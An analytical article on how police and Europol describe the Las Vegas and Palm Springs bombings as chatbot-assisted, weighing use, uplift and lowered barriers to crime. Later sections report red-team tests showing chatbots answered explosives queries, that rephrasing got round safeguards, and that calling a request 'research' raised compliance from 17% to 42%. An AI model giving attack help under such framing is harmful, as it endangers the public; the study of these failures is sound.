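# How police describe chatbot-assisted attacks as AI-enabled threats

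## What police said about the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

Police in the United States and Europe now often mention artificial intelligence (AI) when they describe how someone prepared an attack. In one widely reported case, on 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, stopped a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself moments before the fireworks and fuel in the truck exploded. Six days later the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department (LVMPD) announced that he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the explosion, which its sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called a "game changer".

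ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. Companies build safeguards into their chatbots that are meant to make them refuse harmful requests. Most chatbots also keep a chat log, a record of a person's exchanges, which investigators can recover from a device or request from the company.

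Calling an attack of this kind "AI-enabled" implies that AI made it possible, easier or worse, but speakers seldom say which. It helps to distinguish *use* from *uplift*. Use means only that an attacker consulted a chatbot, whether or not it made a difference. Uplift is the ability a chatbot adds beyond what the same person could have had from search engines, books, training or other people. A chat log of the attacker's questions is enough to prove use. To prove uplift, investigators would also have to know what the chatbot answered, whether the attacker acted on it, and what he already knew or could easily have found elsewhere.

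### Las Vegas before the chat log

The first police statements dealt with the truck, the driver and the possibility of terrorism. Hours earlier another man had driven a truck into a New Year crowd in New Orleans, and reporters wanted to know whether the two attacks were connected. On 1 January, the FBI's Jeremy Schwartz said the bureau's goals were to identify the driver and then to determine whether the explosion was terrorism (O'Neil and Snow, 2025, *Firework mortars, fuel canisters found inside the Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside...*).

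At the next day's briefing, Kenny Cooper of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) said the device's components were mainly consumer fireworks, along with fuel and some exploding targets of the sort sold in sporting goods shops, according to the transcript in CNN's *Officials Hold Briefing on Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion* (2025). One reporter asked whether this was really a bomb or just several flammable things in the back of a truck. Cooper said he wanted to be careful with his language, then answered that the level of sophistication was "not what we would expect" from someone with Livelsberger's military experience. McMahill also doubted that the driver had done it "as well as he was expecting".

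Nobody brought up AI. Investigators had not yet searched the phones or computers, which McMahill said are usually very informative. He was also careful that day about what to call the event. Asked if it was a suicide mission, he agreed to call it a "suicide" with a bombing immediately afterwards, and added, "I'm not giving it any other labels."

On 3 January investigators released excerpts from letters Livelsberger had left, in which he described the explosion as a "wakeup call" for the country and denied that it was a terrorist attack. Spencer Evans, who led the FBI's Las Vegas office, said it appeared to be "a tragic case of suicide" by a decorated veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and other problems. Associated Press' *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion wrote it was intended as...* (2025), which covered the briefing, reported that Livelsberger had joined the Army in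 2006, belonged to the Green Berets (the Army's Special Forces), deployed twice to Afghanistan and held five Bronze Stars. Investigators suspected that he had planned something more damaging, but the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force of what the article called a "crudely built explosive".

By the end of the first week, the public had a coherent account of the Las Vegas bombing that did not involve AI. A highly trained and troubled soldier had packed a truck with things anyone can buy, and the bomb was cruder than the ATF would have expected from someone with his training.

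### The briefing of 7 January

McMahill then returned with the chat log. He told reporters that police had "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to "help plan his attack", according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). He called it a "concerning moment" and said the case was "instructive" for other law enforcement agencies.

The sheriff's best-known sentence has been reported in two versions. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* quotes him describing "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT "is utilized to help an individual build a particular device". Tucker, in *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI to plan blast*, quotes him as saying, "Certainly, I think this is the first incident on US soil". He may have made the point twice,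 or reporters may have transcribed it differently. In both versions, he hedged the claim as something he knew of or believed and did not present it as a finding.

Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren went through the questions themselves, and showed a number of the prompts on screen. Between them, Scripps News' *Investigators: Soldier used AI to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion*, CBS News, and Catalini (2025), in *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas used generative...*, reported these subjects:

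- how much explosive he would need, and how fireworks compare with TNT and other explosives
- where to buy fireworks, and how much to buy
- exploding targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether a bullet would set the explosives off
- whether fireworks were legal in Arizona
- how to buy a phone without giving identifying information (in the Scripps account, a firearm)

Some of these questions did not lead to action. The one about Arizona fits a journal on his phone, in which he considered carrying out the plan at the Grand Canyon's glass skywalk. He then changed his mind, and police did not know why. If he did ask about buying a gun anonymously, he seems not to have acted on the answer, since the ATF had traced both of his guns by 2 January and found that he had bought them legally.

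At the same briefing, Cooper said the truck had held at least 60 pounds of explosive material, as well as fuel and a large quantity of birdshot (70 pounds according to Catalini, 75 according to Scripps News). He interpreted the birdshot as "an attempt to weaponize the device", which is hard to reconcile with Livelsberger's written statement that he meant to kill only himself. Cooper said the explosion could have been much greater, but he declined to guess whether Livelsberger had tried and failed to cause a larger one or had backed out. Koren said the exploding targets were not the product Livelsberger believed he had bought. Seven bystanders had minor injuries, and the hotel had almost no damage.

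An OpenAI spokesperson responded the same day, saying that the company designs its models "to refuse harmful instructions". In this case, the spokesperson said, ChatGPT had responded with "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company said it was working with the police. Although the statement defends the company, it also confirms that the safeguards did not stop ChatGPT from answering at least some of what he asked.

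Tucker noted that the police did not say what ChatGPT had answered. Reporters asked whether any agency could have flagged the prompts in advance, and McMahill said he did not believe that capability exists. Investigators were still waiting to get into a laptop, a second phone and a smartwatch.

Police had also found a six-page document on Livelsberger's phone. At this briefing, McMahill offered an opinion on what the chat log meant, but he was as strict about Livelsberger's writings as he had been on 2 January. He said, "I will not provide an opinion on what the documents mean".

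### Use, novelty and contribution

In his statement, McMahill claimed that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, that this was new, and that ChatGPT helped him build the device. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The Las Vegas bomber almost certainly used ChatGPT. Police had his prompts and showed them, and OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had replied.

The sheriff claimed only that this was the first case he knew of in the United States involving ChatGPT. None of the news reports describes a search for earlier cases. He may well have been right, since ChatGPT had been public for only about two years. But we can learn little about the danger from the fact that a case was the first of its kind. What the bomber found matters more, as it would have for the first bomber to use a search engine.

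The claim that the chatbot contributed is in the phrase "help an individual build". It is probably true in a weak sense, since a man who asks where to buy fireworks, gets an answer and goes shopping has had some help, much as he might from a shop assistant. If the claim means uplift, the police disclosed very little to support or refute it. They released Livelsberger's questions without the answers, and did not match any answer to a choice he then made. The question most likely to show uplift is whether a bullet would set off the explosives, which Koren called an "important component" of the inquiries. Yet Cooper said that the source of ignition "cannot be confirmed or eliminated". The flash from the gun was one of several possibilities, and it is a different mechanism from the one Livelsberger had asked about.

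It is unclear what the Las Vegas bomber could have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that the information was already public, but the subjects on Koren's list make this easy to believe, since a search engine will find a fireworks shop or a state's fireworks law. The bomber's career also suggests that he didn't need ChatGPT, and security analysts have since raised further doubts about whether he did.

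Livelsberger's career as a Green Beret is weaker evidence of expertise in explosives than it looks, because Green Berets specialise. He asked ChatGPT how fireworks compare with TNT, and may not have known the answer. He may also have known how to find out and preferred the quicker route. In that case the chatbot saved him time, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than "game changer" suggests. Cooper's remark of 2 January, made before anyone was talking about AI, seems the best single piece of evidence. The device fell short of what the ATF would have expected from Livelsberger's experience alone, so any ability that ChatGPT added did not show in the result. This doesn't settle the matter, because he may have held back on purpose.

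The phrase "game changer" was more a forecast than a description of this bombing. McMahill said police had known that "AI was going to change the game at some point". Europol, the European Union's police agency, had already argued in 2023 that chatbots make crime easier, and US intelligence agencies had circulated their own warnings. The chat log confirmed the expectation that attackers would consult chatbots, but it didn't show how much they would gain by doing so.

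### The Palm Springs complaint

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four people, wrecked the clinic and threw debris across 250 yards. The embryos stored at the clinic survived. The FBI called the site "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California" (Los Angeles Times, *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb, feds say*). Bartkus believed that people should not be born without their consent and that it is better not to exist. The FBI treated the attack as terrorism.

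AI was first mentioned publicly in this case on 4 June, when federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington. They charged him with providing material support to a terrorist, alleging that he had supplied Bartkus with ammonium nitrate, which can be used to make explosives. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support...*, which summarises the FBI affidavit, mentions AI in one sentence. According to records from an "AI chat application", Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel three days before Park came to stay. The summary does not name the application.

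Park arrived on 25 January, so the query dates from 22 January, nearly four months before the bombing. He had sent about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate shortly before he travelled. During his two-week stay, the two men were "running experiments" in a detached garage, where agents later found large amounts of chemicals. Days before the attack, Park paid for another 90 pounds, bringing the total to about 270.

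Both men also had other sources of knowledge. According to the complaint, Park had been buying ammonium nitrate since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and agents found handwritten notes on explosives in his home (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility clinic*). Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, told reporters that Park had a recipe resembling the one behind the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and that the FBI believed he knew how to make that type of bomb (CBS News, *Man charged in Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*). Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled in assembling explosive devices and had long built rockets. A YouTube channel that appears to have been his had videos going back at least six years that suggested an interest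 in homemade explosives (ABC News, *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube*).

The chatbot looks like one source of information among several, and a late one, though it may still have mattered. Ding and colleagues reported that Bartkus had asked about explosives, detonation velocity and fuel mixtures, and that the exchange centred on how to create the most powerful blast. Those questions are closer to bomb design than most of what Livelsberger asked, and even experienced amateurs can learn more. But prosecutors did not allege that the chatbot's answers had shaped the bomb. They could hardly have done so with confidence, because even the main ingredient was uncertain. According to the complaint, ammonium nitrate could have been part of the explosive mixture, but analysis of the blast site had not "conclusively established" it.

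### Which man used the chatbot

News reports differed on who had asked the questions. Fox News (2025) said Park asked them just days before the attack. CNBC reported in a headline that both "suspects" had used an AI chat program to help plan the bombing. *Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, cites the CNBC story and also names both men as users.

The complaint attributes the questions to Bartkus alone. The Justice Department states this in its summary, and Ding and colleagues, who worked from the complaint itself, also report that Bartkus asked them. The date is also evidence against Fox's version, in which "three days before Park arrived" seems to have become "days before the attack", with Park's name carried over from the same sentence. A query from either man a few days before the bombing would suggest last-minute help with the device itself,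 but the actual query came before two weeks of experiments and several months of further preparation.

No court tested these allegations because Park died before trial. A grand jury indicted him for malicious destruction of property, and he arrived at a federal detention centre in Los Angeles on 13 June. He died there on 24 June, and the county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, as reported in Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* (2025). The account of his AI query therefore remains an allegation in a sworn document, though it rests more on stored records than on anyone's memory.

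### A headline and a line in an affidavit

Officials in both cases had a log of questions about explosives, but they gave it very different emphasis. In Las Vegas, the sheriff made the log a main theme of a news conference and told reporters that it marked a change in policing. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors gave it one sentence, between the shipments of chemicals and the garage experiments. The same Justice Department release quotes the Attorney General, the FBI Director, the US Attorney and Davis, none of whom mentions AI.

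According to the Los Angeles Times, Davis was worried that no law enforcement agency had really been tracking the two men, and that "they could on their own put together such a destructive device". People who talk about AI-enabled attacks usually express the same fear, that unknown people will have unexpected abilities. Davis did not mention a chatbot when he described this fear, although his own agents had the chatbot records.

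One would expect police to have emphasized AI more in the Palm Springs case, where the bomb was far more destructive and the query was closer to its design. The kind of document probably explains part of the difference. An affidavit has to support a charge against a particular person, and the charge against Park depended on what he had shipped. The AI query was useful mainly because it helped to show what Bartkus wanted the chemical for at about the time Park was sending it. In Las Vegas, McMahill had nobody left to charge, so he did not have to tie the chat log to a specific act.

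Prosecutors were restrained about AI, but it soon reached the headlines. CNBC built its story around the one sentence on the chatbot, under a headline that began "FBI says". The AI Incident Database was more careful in one respect. Its Palm Springs entry refers readers to editors' notes on the Las Vegas case about a "but-for" standard of causation, which in ordinary legal usage is a test of whether the harm would have happened without the thing in question. Neither the LVMPD nor the Justice Department had said that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot.

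## Europol's claim that chatbots make crime easier

Europol has made the broader claim that chatbots lower the *barrier to entry* to crime, meaning the skill, time, money or contacts a person needs to commit a given crime. The claim is about everyone who might commit that crime, so it doesn't depend on what would have happened in any one case. If the barrier falls, some people who would have given up, or never started, will go ahead.

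A lower barrier is different from both use and uplift. Many attackers could consult chatbots without the barrier falling, if they would have found the same information elsewhere just as quickly. The barrier could also fall without uplift in the strict sense. If someone learns from a chatbot in an hour what he could have worked out with a search engine in a week, he has gained no ability that was out of his reach, but more people will spend an hour on a plan than a week.

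No single case can prove or refute Europol's claim that chatbots make crime easier. The claim is mostly about people with less training, so a trained soldier who didn't need ChatGPT is poor evidence against it. A novice who succeeds with a chatbot's help supports it only weakly, because some novices succeeded before chatbots existed. Testing the claim would require comparing many people with and without a chatbot, or finding a change in crime that other causes couldn't explain.

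A chatbot can lower part of the barrier to an attack by supplying knowledge and saving time, but Bartkus also needed a large quantity of ammonium nitrate, which prosecutors say he got from Park.

### The 2023 workshops

The fullest public statement of the argument is Europol's *ChatGPT*, published on 27 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. Europol's Innovation Lab, which studies new technology for European police, held workshops with the agency's specialists in fields including organised crime, cybercrime and counterterrorism. They looked for ways criminals could abuse ChatGPT and ways it could help investigators.

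The specialists identified the criminal uses with GPT-3.5, the model then behind the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month and said it was less likely to answer requests for disallowed content. Europol rechecked the criminal uses on GPT-4 and found that all of them still worked. Some of the harmful answers were more advanced than GPT-3.5's.

The recheck is the part of Europol's work that most resembles an experiment, and its result is useful because it contradicted what OpenAI had said about the new model. Europol also found that users could get round many of the safeguards by rephrasing a request, although OpenAI had closed some of these loopholes and one well-known workaround no longer worked. However, Europol did not publish how many uses it had tried or what it counted as "working". It described the public examples as only "a glimpse of what is possible", and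 a longer version restricted to law enforcement may contain more.

Another problem is that experts did the testing. A specialist knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer, whereas the barrier claim is about people who can do neither. Europol warned that ChatGPT's answers were often basic, could change with slight rewording of the question, and in many cases sounded plausible but were wrong. These faults matter most to beginners, who are the least likely to notice them. Europol used ChatGPT to write the definitions of AI terms in its own report, but it presumably had people who could check them.

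### Freely available, but easier to use

Europol conceded that all the information ChatGPT provides is "freely available on the internet", but argued that the chatbot makes it "significantly easier" to understand and carry out various crimes, because a user can ask about his own situation and get specific steps in reply. With a search engine, he would have to find and summarise the material himself. Europol thought skipping this work would give people "a much quicker gateway into a new field".

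OpenAI made nearly the same concession after the Las Vegas bombing, when it said that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information that was already public. OpenAI offered this as a defence, whereas Europol thought there could still be a serious problem. Europol seems right that public availability doesn't rule one out. People pay for teachers who will answer their questions, even though most of what a university teaches is freely available.

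But Europol's conclusion depends on three steps. The chatbot has to turn public information into usable instructions, the user has to understand the subject faster as a result, and this understanding has to make him more likely to succeed at the crime. The workshops produced evidence for the first step, and the second is plausible. Europol asserted the third, along with the word "significantly", without measuring either. It described no comparison between beginners using ChatGPT and beginners using only a search engine, and no test of whether better instructions got anyone closer to committing a crime.

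How much this gap matters depends on the crime. It is small for phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Europol pointed out that bad spelling and grammar used to give many of these messages away, and that someone with only basic English could now write a convincing one with a chatbot. The message is the tool of the crime, so the chatbot does the part the criminal couldn't. Malicious software is similar. Europol noted that ChatGPT could already write simple tools for people with no technical knowledge, and cited a December 2022 demonstration in which the security company Check Point used it to create a complete attack, from the first deceptive email to remote control of the victim's computer.

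For a bombing, the chatbot provides only advice. The attacker still has to obtain the materials and build a working device without being caught or killing himself first. The public report offers the least evidence for the last step of the argument here, where that evidence is most needed.

### How little the report says about terrorism

The 2023 report has a brief passage on terrorism at the end of a section on fraud and impersonation. Europol wrote that ChatGPT could help people gather information that may facilitate terrorist activities, and gave terrorism financing and anonymous file sharing as examples. The rest of the passage is about propaganda and disinformation. The public version does not mention explosives or weapons.

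However, Europol wrote in its conclusion that ChatGPT is "already able to facilitate" many criminal activities, including "terrorism and child sexual exploitation". This is defensible if read narrowly, since financing terrorism and spreading terrorist propaganda are themselves offences in the EU. But anyone who read only the conclusion would probably think of attacks. The published examples don't support a claim about planning an attack, though the police-only version may well go further, since counterterrorism specialists took part in the workshops.

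### AI in Europol's cybercrime reports

Europol's Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA), a recurring report on cybercrime in the EU, has returned to the claim that chatbots make crime easier. It covers crimes such as online fraud, ransomware (malicious software used for extortion) and the sexual exploitation of children online. It does not cover bombings, so even its best-supported findings provide little evidence about the attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs. Its advantage over the 2023 workshops is that it draws on real investigations.

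In its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024), which looks back on 2023, Europol wrote that AI was becoming a common tool for cybercriminals. It reported that services on the dark web (a part of the internet that requires special software) were helping fraudsters write scripts and phishing emails. Criminals were also selling "malicious" LLMs that lack the usual safeguards, which Europol had raised as a possibility the year before.

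The 2024 edition is less definite about the entry barrier itself. Europol wrote that new technologies in general "effectively lower the entry barriers", and gave this as one reason the number of cybercriminals was growing. For AI in particular, it predicted that tools "will lower the entry barrier to cybercrime", in a passage headed "AI-assisted cybercrime has only just begun".

The next edition, Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), is mainly about the trade in stolen data. One of its key findings is that LLMs and other generative AI are making social engineering more effective. Social engineering means manipulating people into handing over information or access, most commonly through phishing. Europol cited research in which people clicked on links in LLM-written phishing messages significantly more often than in messages that humans had probably written. This kind of measurement was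 missing in 2023. It shows that the messages work better, but not that less skilled people have started to send them.

The same edition gives examples of services other than chatbots that had already made cybercrime easier. LabHost, a website that police disrupted in 2024, rented out ready-made phishing kits for about $250 a month and had around 10,000 users. Cracked and Nulled, two forums that police took down in January 2025, had millions of users each and offered hacking tools to people with limited technical skills. According to Europol, they also offered AI-based tools that could scan automatically for security weaknesses. If the number of unskilled cybercriminals grew in these years, it would be hard to tell how much of the growth came from chatbots and how much from services like these.

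Some of what Europol called "abuse of AI" doesn't lower the barrier to committing crime. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Europol described how criminals watch for names that the assistants invent repeatedly, then publish malicious packages under those names and wait for programmers to install them. AI creates the opportunity for this crime, but exploiting it takes a fair amount of skill.

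### The 2026 edition: title and contents

The subtitle of Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) is "How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime". In the foreword, the agency's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, singled out AI among the technologies that criminals were rapidly exploiting. The introduction makes the barrier claim in the present tense, linking a lower barrier to the growing accessibility of AI tools.

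The section on automation and AI is three paragraphs long and has no figures or cases. In the chapter on online fraud, Europol acknowledged that technology was making it easier for scammers to get started, but judged that the main change in how they operated was their use of more sophisticated telecommunications equipment. Its example was a criminal network that had run about 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many SIM cards, with 40,000 cards in total. The network's customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts.

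The AI material elsewhere in the report is more concrete. Europol described the following as already happening:

- Fraudsters use generative AI to personalise their messages, and to impersonate bank or police staff.
- Fraudulent call centres use it to write conversation scripts and to help with coding.
- Voice bots screen potential victims in large numbers before a human operator takes over.
- Offenders produce synthetic child sexual abuse material. An investigation into one subscription service identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests.

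Most of these practices help existing criminal groups work faster and reach more victims. This is serious, but it is only indirect evidence that chatbots make it easier to start committing crime, because a fraud centre that adds voice bots was already committing fraud.

Europol was less consistent about AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. In the fraud chapter, it called them "a developing driver for crime" and expected them to raise the threat from fraud to "unprecedented levels". In the closing outlook, it wrote that cybercriminals "have already begun" to use agents that can run entire criminal operations with little or no human involvement. Both statements could be true if such use is still rare. But Europol gave no example, so readers can't tell how much of this its investigators have seen and how much they expect.

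### Chatbots in Europol's terrorism reports

Attacks like those in Las Vegas and Palm Springs are closer to the subject of a different annual Europol publication, the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT)*. The executive summary of the 2025 edition, which covers 2024, mentions generative AI only as a means of producing and spreading propaganda and hate speech, and does not mention using it to plan attacks.

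A year later, however, Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) stated that terrorists and violent extremists had used "AI-driven applications" for preliminary research to prepare attacks. Its chapter on right-wing extremism added that AI had created new opportunities to gather information for planning them. These are claims that AI was actually used, like the one the Las Vegas police could support with a chat log. Europol did not say how many cases it was referring to, what the applications had answered, or whether the answers had helped. It explicitly mentioned chatbots only in connection with recruitment, propaganda and online engagement.

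None of the case examples in the 2026 report involves a chatbot. The closest is a Belgian case from September 2025, in which two young men tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure. They had looked for instructions through ordinary internet searches, and Europol noted that these searches led to their detection.

Europol also made a similar claim about terrorism, again in two forms. It wrote in one chapter that modern technology "continued to lower the barriers" to sophisticated attacks, and in the outlook that technological developments "may" do so. It did not single out chatbots in either place, and its discussion of new attack methods is about things like drones and 3D-printed weapons.

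The attacks Europol counted were mostly simple. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings and 11 bombings. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. Jihadists continued to discuss more complex methods, but Europol wrote that a lack of "operational experience or adequate contacts" limited their ambitions. A chatbot might make up for some of the missing experience, but how it would supply the contacts is much less clear.

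## Did the chatbots add to what attackers could do?

Someone can accept that both bombers consulted chatbots and still doubt that it made much difference. For the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings, the sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

1. The information the chatbot gave was available elsewhere.
2. The attacker had skill, materials or helpers of his own.
3. The attack was no worse than attacks people had planned without AI.
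4. So the chatbot added little.

Premise 1 looks right for most of what Livelsberger asked. It is harder to check for Palm Springs because prosecutors did not describe the chatbot's answers, though the FBI said Park already had a bomb recipe. Europol pointed out the gap in this premise in 2023, when it argued that a chatbot can make public information "significantly easier" to understand and act on.

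Premise 2 is much stronger for Palm Springs than for Las Vegas. Bartkus had a supplier and apparently years of practice, while it is uncertain how much Livelsberger knew about explosives.

How much a chatbot added to an attack depends on what the same man would have done without it. Premise 3 instead compares the attack with earlier ones. The premise is true of Las Vegas, where the explosion killed no bystanders. The Palm Springs bomb was far more destructive, but people could build such bombs long before chatbots, as the Oklahoma City bombing showed. But if a chatbot helps someone build a mediocre bomb when he would otherwise have given up, the attack happens only because of the chatbot, even though it is no worse than many earlier ones.

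The argument shows that neither bomber probably needed a chatbot, and it is strongest for Bartkus. It doesn't show as clearly that the chatbots had no effect, and it doesn't apply to attackers with no training.

### Experts and novices

Uplift can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = chance of success with a chatbot − chance of success without one

The figures in this table are invented.

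| Attacker | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot | Uplift | Successes that needed the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 80 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 2 points | 2 of 82 (about 2%) |
| Novice | 5 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 10 points | 10 of 15 (about 67%) |

The last column approximates the "but-for" test, if we assume that a chatbot never turns a success into a failure. On these numbers, an expert who succeeded after using a chatbot would almost certainly have succeeded without it. The same chat log would be much more worrying if it belonged to a successful novice, who is more likely to have needed the chatbot's help.

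The number of successful attacks that chatbots add also depends on how many people try. If 10 experts and 100 novices all use chatbots, the experts gain 0.2 successful attacks in total and the novices gain 10.

Nobody knows how much a chatbot raises a novice's chances of carrying out an attack. If novices mostly fail because they can't get materials or lose their nerve, a chatbot might raise their chances from, say, 5 in 100 to 6 in 100, and the sceptics would be right that it adds little for novices too.

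### Efficiency or new capability

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin made a detailed sceptical case in the journal *CTC Sentinel* in May 2026. They used affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something an environment makes possible for a person or animal. A tree, for example, can provide food, refuge or a lookout post. A tool's affordances are what people can do with it, whether or not its designers intended those uses. One of their examples is a cheap Swiss timer made for motorists at parking meters, which the Provisional IRA adapted for its bombs in the 1970s.

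The theory also allows for a *false affordance*, where a tool seems to offer something it doesn't. A chatbot's confident but wrong answer about explosives would be an example.

Glazzard and his co-authors asked what terrorists could do with generative AI, how easily they could get it, and what they would achieve. They thought access was easy. For researching targets and methods, they found "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities", and they saw little evidence that anyone had used a chatbot to find a previously unknown method of attack. They also acknowledged that researchers have barely studied the question, which may partly explain the lack of evidence. They cited a systematic review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which addressed, in passing, how better access to information might help terrorists.

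Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS. They expected AI's help with planning to be "evolutionary rather than transformational". Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and AI does not remove these problems. But they did predict a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", which is roughly what the table's novice row shows, though the increase they expected is smaller.

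The "pandemonium narrative" is the assumption that each new technology will give terrorists catastrophic new powers. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke argued that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as attack planning. They added that small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

The history of the Islamic State contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics. The group became skilled at building vehicle bombs through trial and error, but the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed and their practical experience was lost. A chatbot can pass on what is in a manual, but it is much less clear that it can replace experienced engineers.

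These are general arguments, and applying them to the 2025 bombings is an inference. Glazzard and his co-authors discussed neither case. Broekaert and Clarke mentioned in passing that an "efilist" had successfully used a chatbot for operational planning. They probably meant Bartkus, whose beliefs fit that label, but they did not discuss what prosecutors had said about him.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, listed the Las Vegas explosion among "mass casualty events" that chatbots had helped to bring about. That is a strange description of an attack that left seven bystanders with minor injuries.

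### Counting plots that involved chatbots

The number of cases can grow just because more people use chatbots, so the growth that the sceptics' opponents often cite doesn't by itself show that chatbots help attackers. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 40 in 100 people use chatbots and that attackers use them at the same rate. Police who search the devices of 100 attackers will find chat logs for about 40 of them, even if chatbots have no effect on attacks. If use rises to 60 in 100 the next year, police will find logs for about 60 of every 100 attackers, and "AI-enabled" attacks will seem to have increased by half.

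Most users never ask a chatbot about explosives, so this *base rate* explains less when the log contains such questions, as it did in both bombings. But many of the people who now ask a chatbot these questions would once have used a search engine.

No public count compares attackers who used chatbots with similar attackers who used only search engines. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which attackers used chatbots. These cases were chosen because they involved AI, so they can show how attackers use it but not whether they do better with it. The eleven plots are also few compared with the 45 completed, failed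 or foiled attacks that Europol counted in the EU in 2025 alone, though many uses of chatbots never become public.

Some of the known cases are documented by little more than a police statement. After arresting a teenager in Montreal in August 2026, police alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning of an attack" and released few other details. In Vienna in April 2025, according to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found that an 18-year-old had shared violent fantasies with ChatGPT and asked it about explosives, but found no imminent plot.

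*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, gives a larger count, which includes mass violence as well as terrorism. It lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll shows how serious the attacks were, but not how many people would have lived if the attackers had had no chatbot, although a reader might take "linked to" that way.

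The November 2025 bombing in Delhi shows how hard it is to isolate a chatbot's contribution, even when investigators know a good deal. McElroy (2026) reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that the group behind the bombing had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. According to CSIS, India's charge sheet reportedly states that the main accused learned about making an explosive device from both YouTube and ChatGPT. This is better evidence than a list of questions put to a chatbot, because it concerns what he learned, but YouTube was available long before ChatGPT.

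### Tests of what chatbots will provide

Experiments can avoid the base-rate problem, because the researchers decide who asks what. Tech Against Terrorism put single questions in English to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. (Some accounts, including DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), turned this into a third of the chatbots.)

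Europol's 2023 workshops did not compare chatbots with web search. Hadley (2026), the group's director, explained in *Guardrails Under Test* that his team did so by having software run equivalent web searches, collecting what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grading the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

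This is direct evidence against premise 1, at least for some questions, but there are several reasons not to read too much into it:

- "At least one" is a low bar when each model gave about 90 answers on average.
- Hadley counts reaching a goal faster or more reliably as uplift, so part of his result may be the efficiency gain that sceptics already accept.
- The sample included two models that other people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards, and these answered almost everything.
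- The team graded text. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, so the test can't show how much further a novice would get.

Hadley calls the figures a lower bound because his team did not rephrase or follow up any question after a refusal and covered only 26 of about 150 types of misuse. His reasons support a lower bound on what chatbots will write, but not on what attackers will achieve.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. The safeguards were therefore relatively strong for bombings like the two in 2025, but they were easy to weaken. When the researchers said a request was for research, without changing its technical content, the models' compliance rate rose from 17% to 42%. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported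 newer results from the same group, in which three in five models failed the group's safety test.

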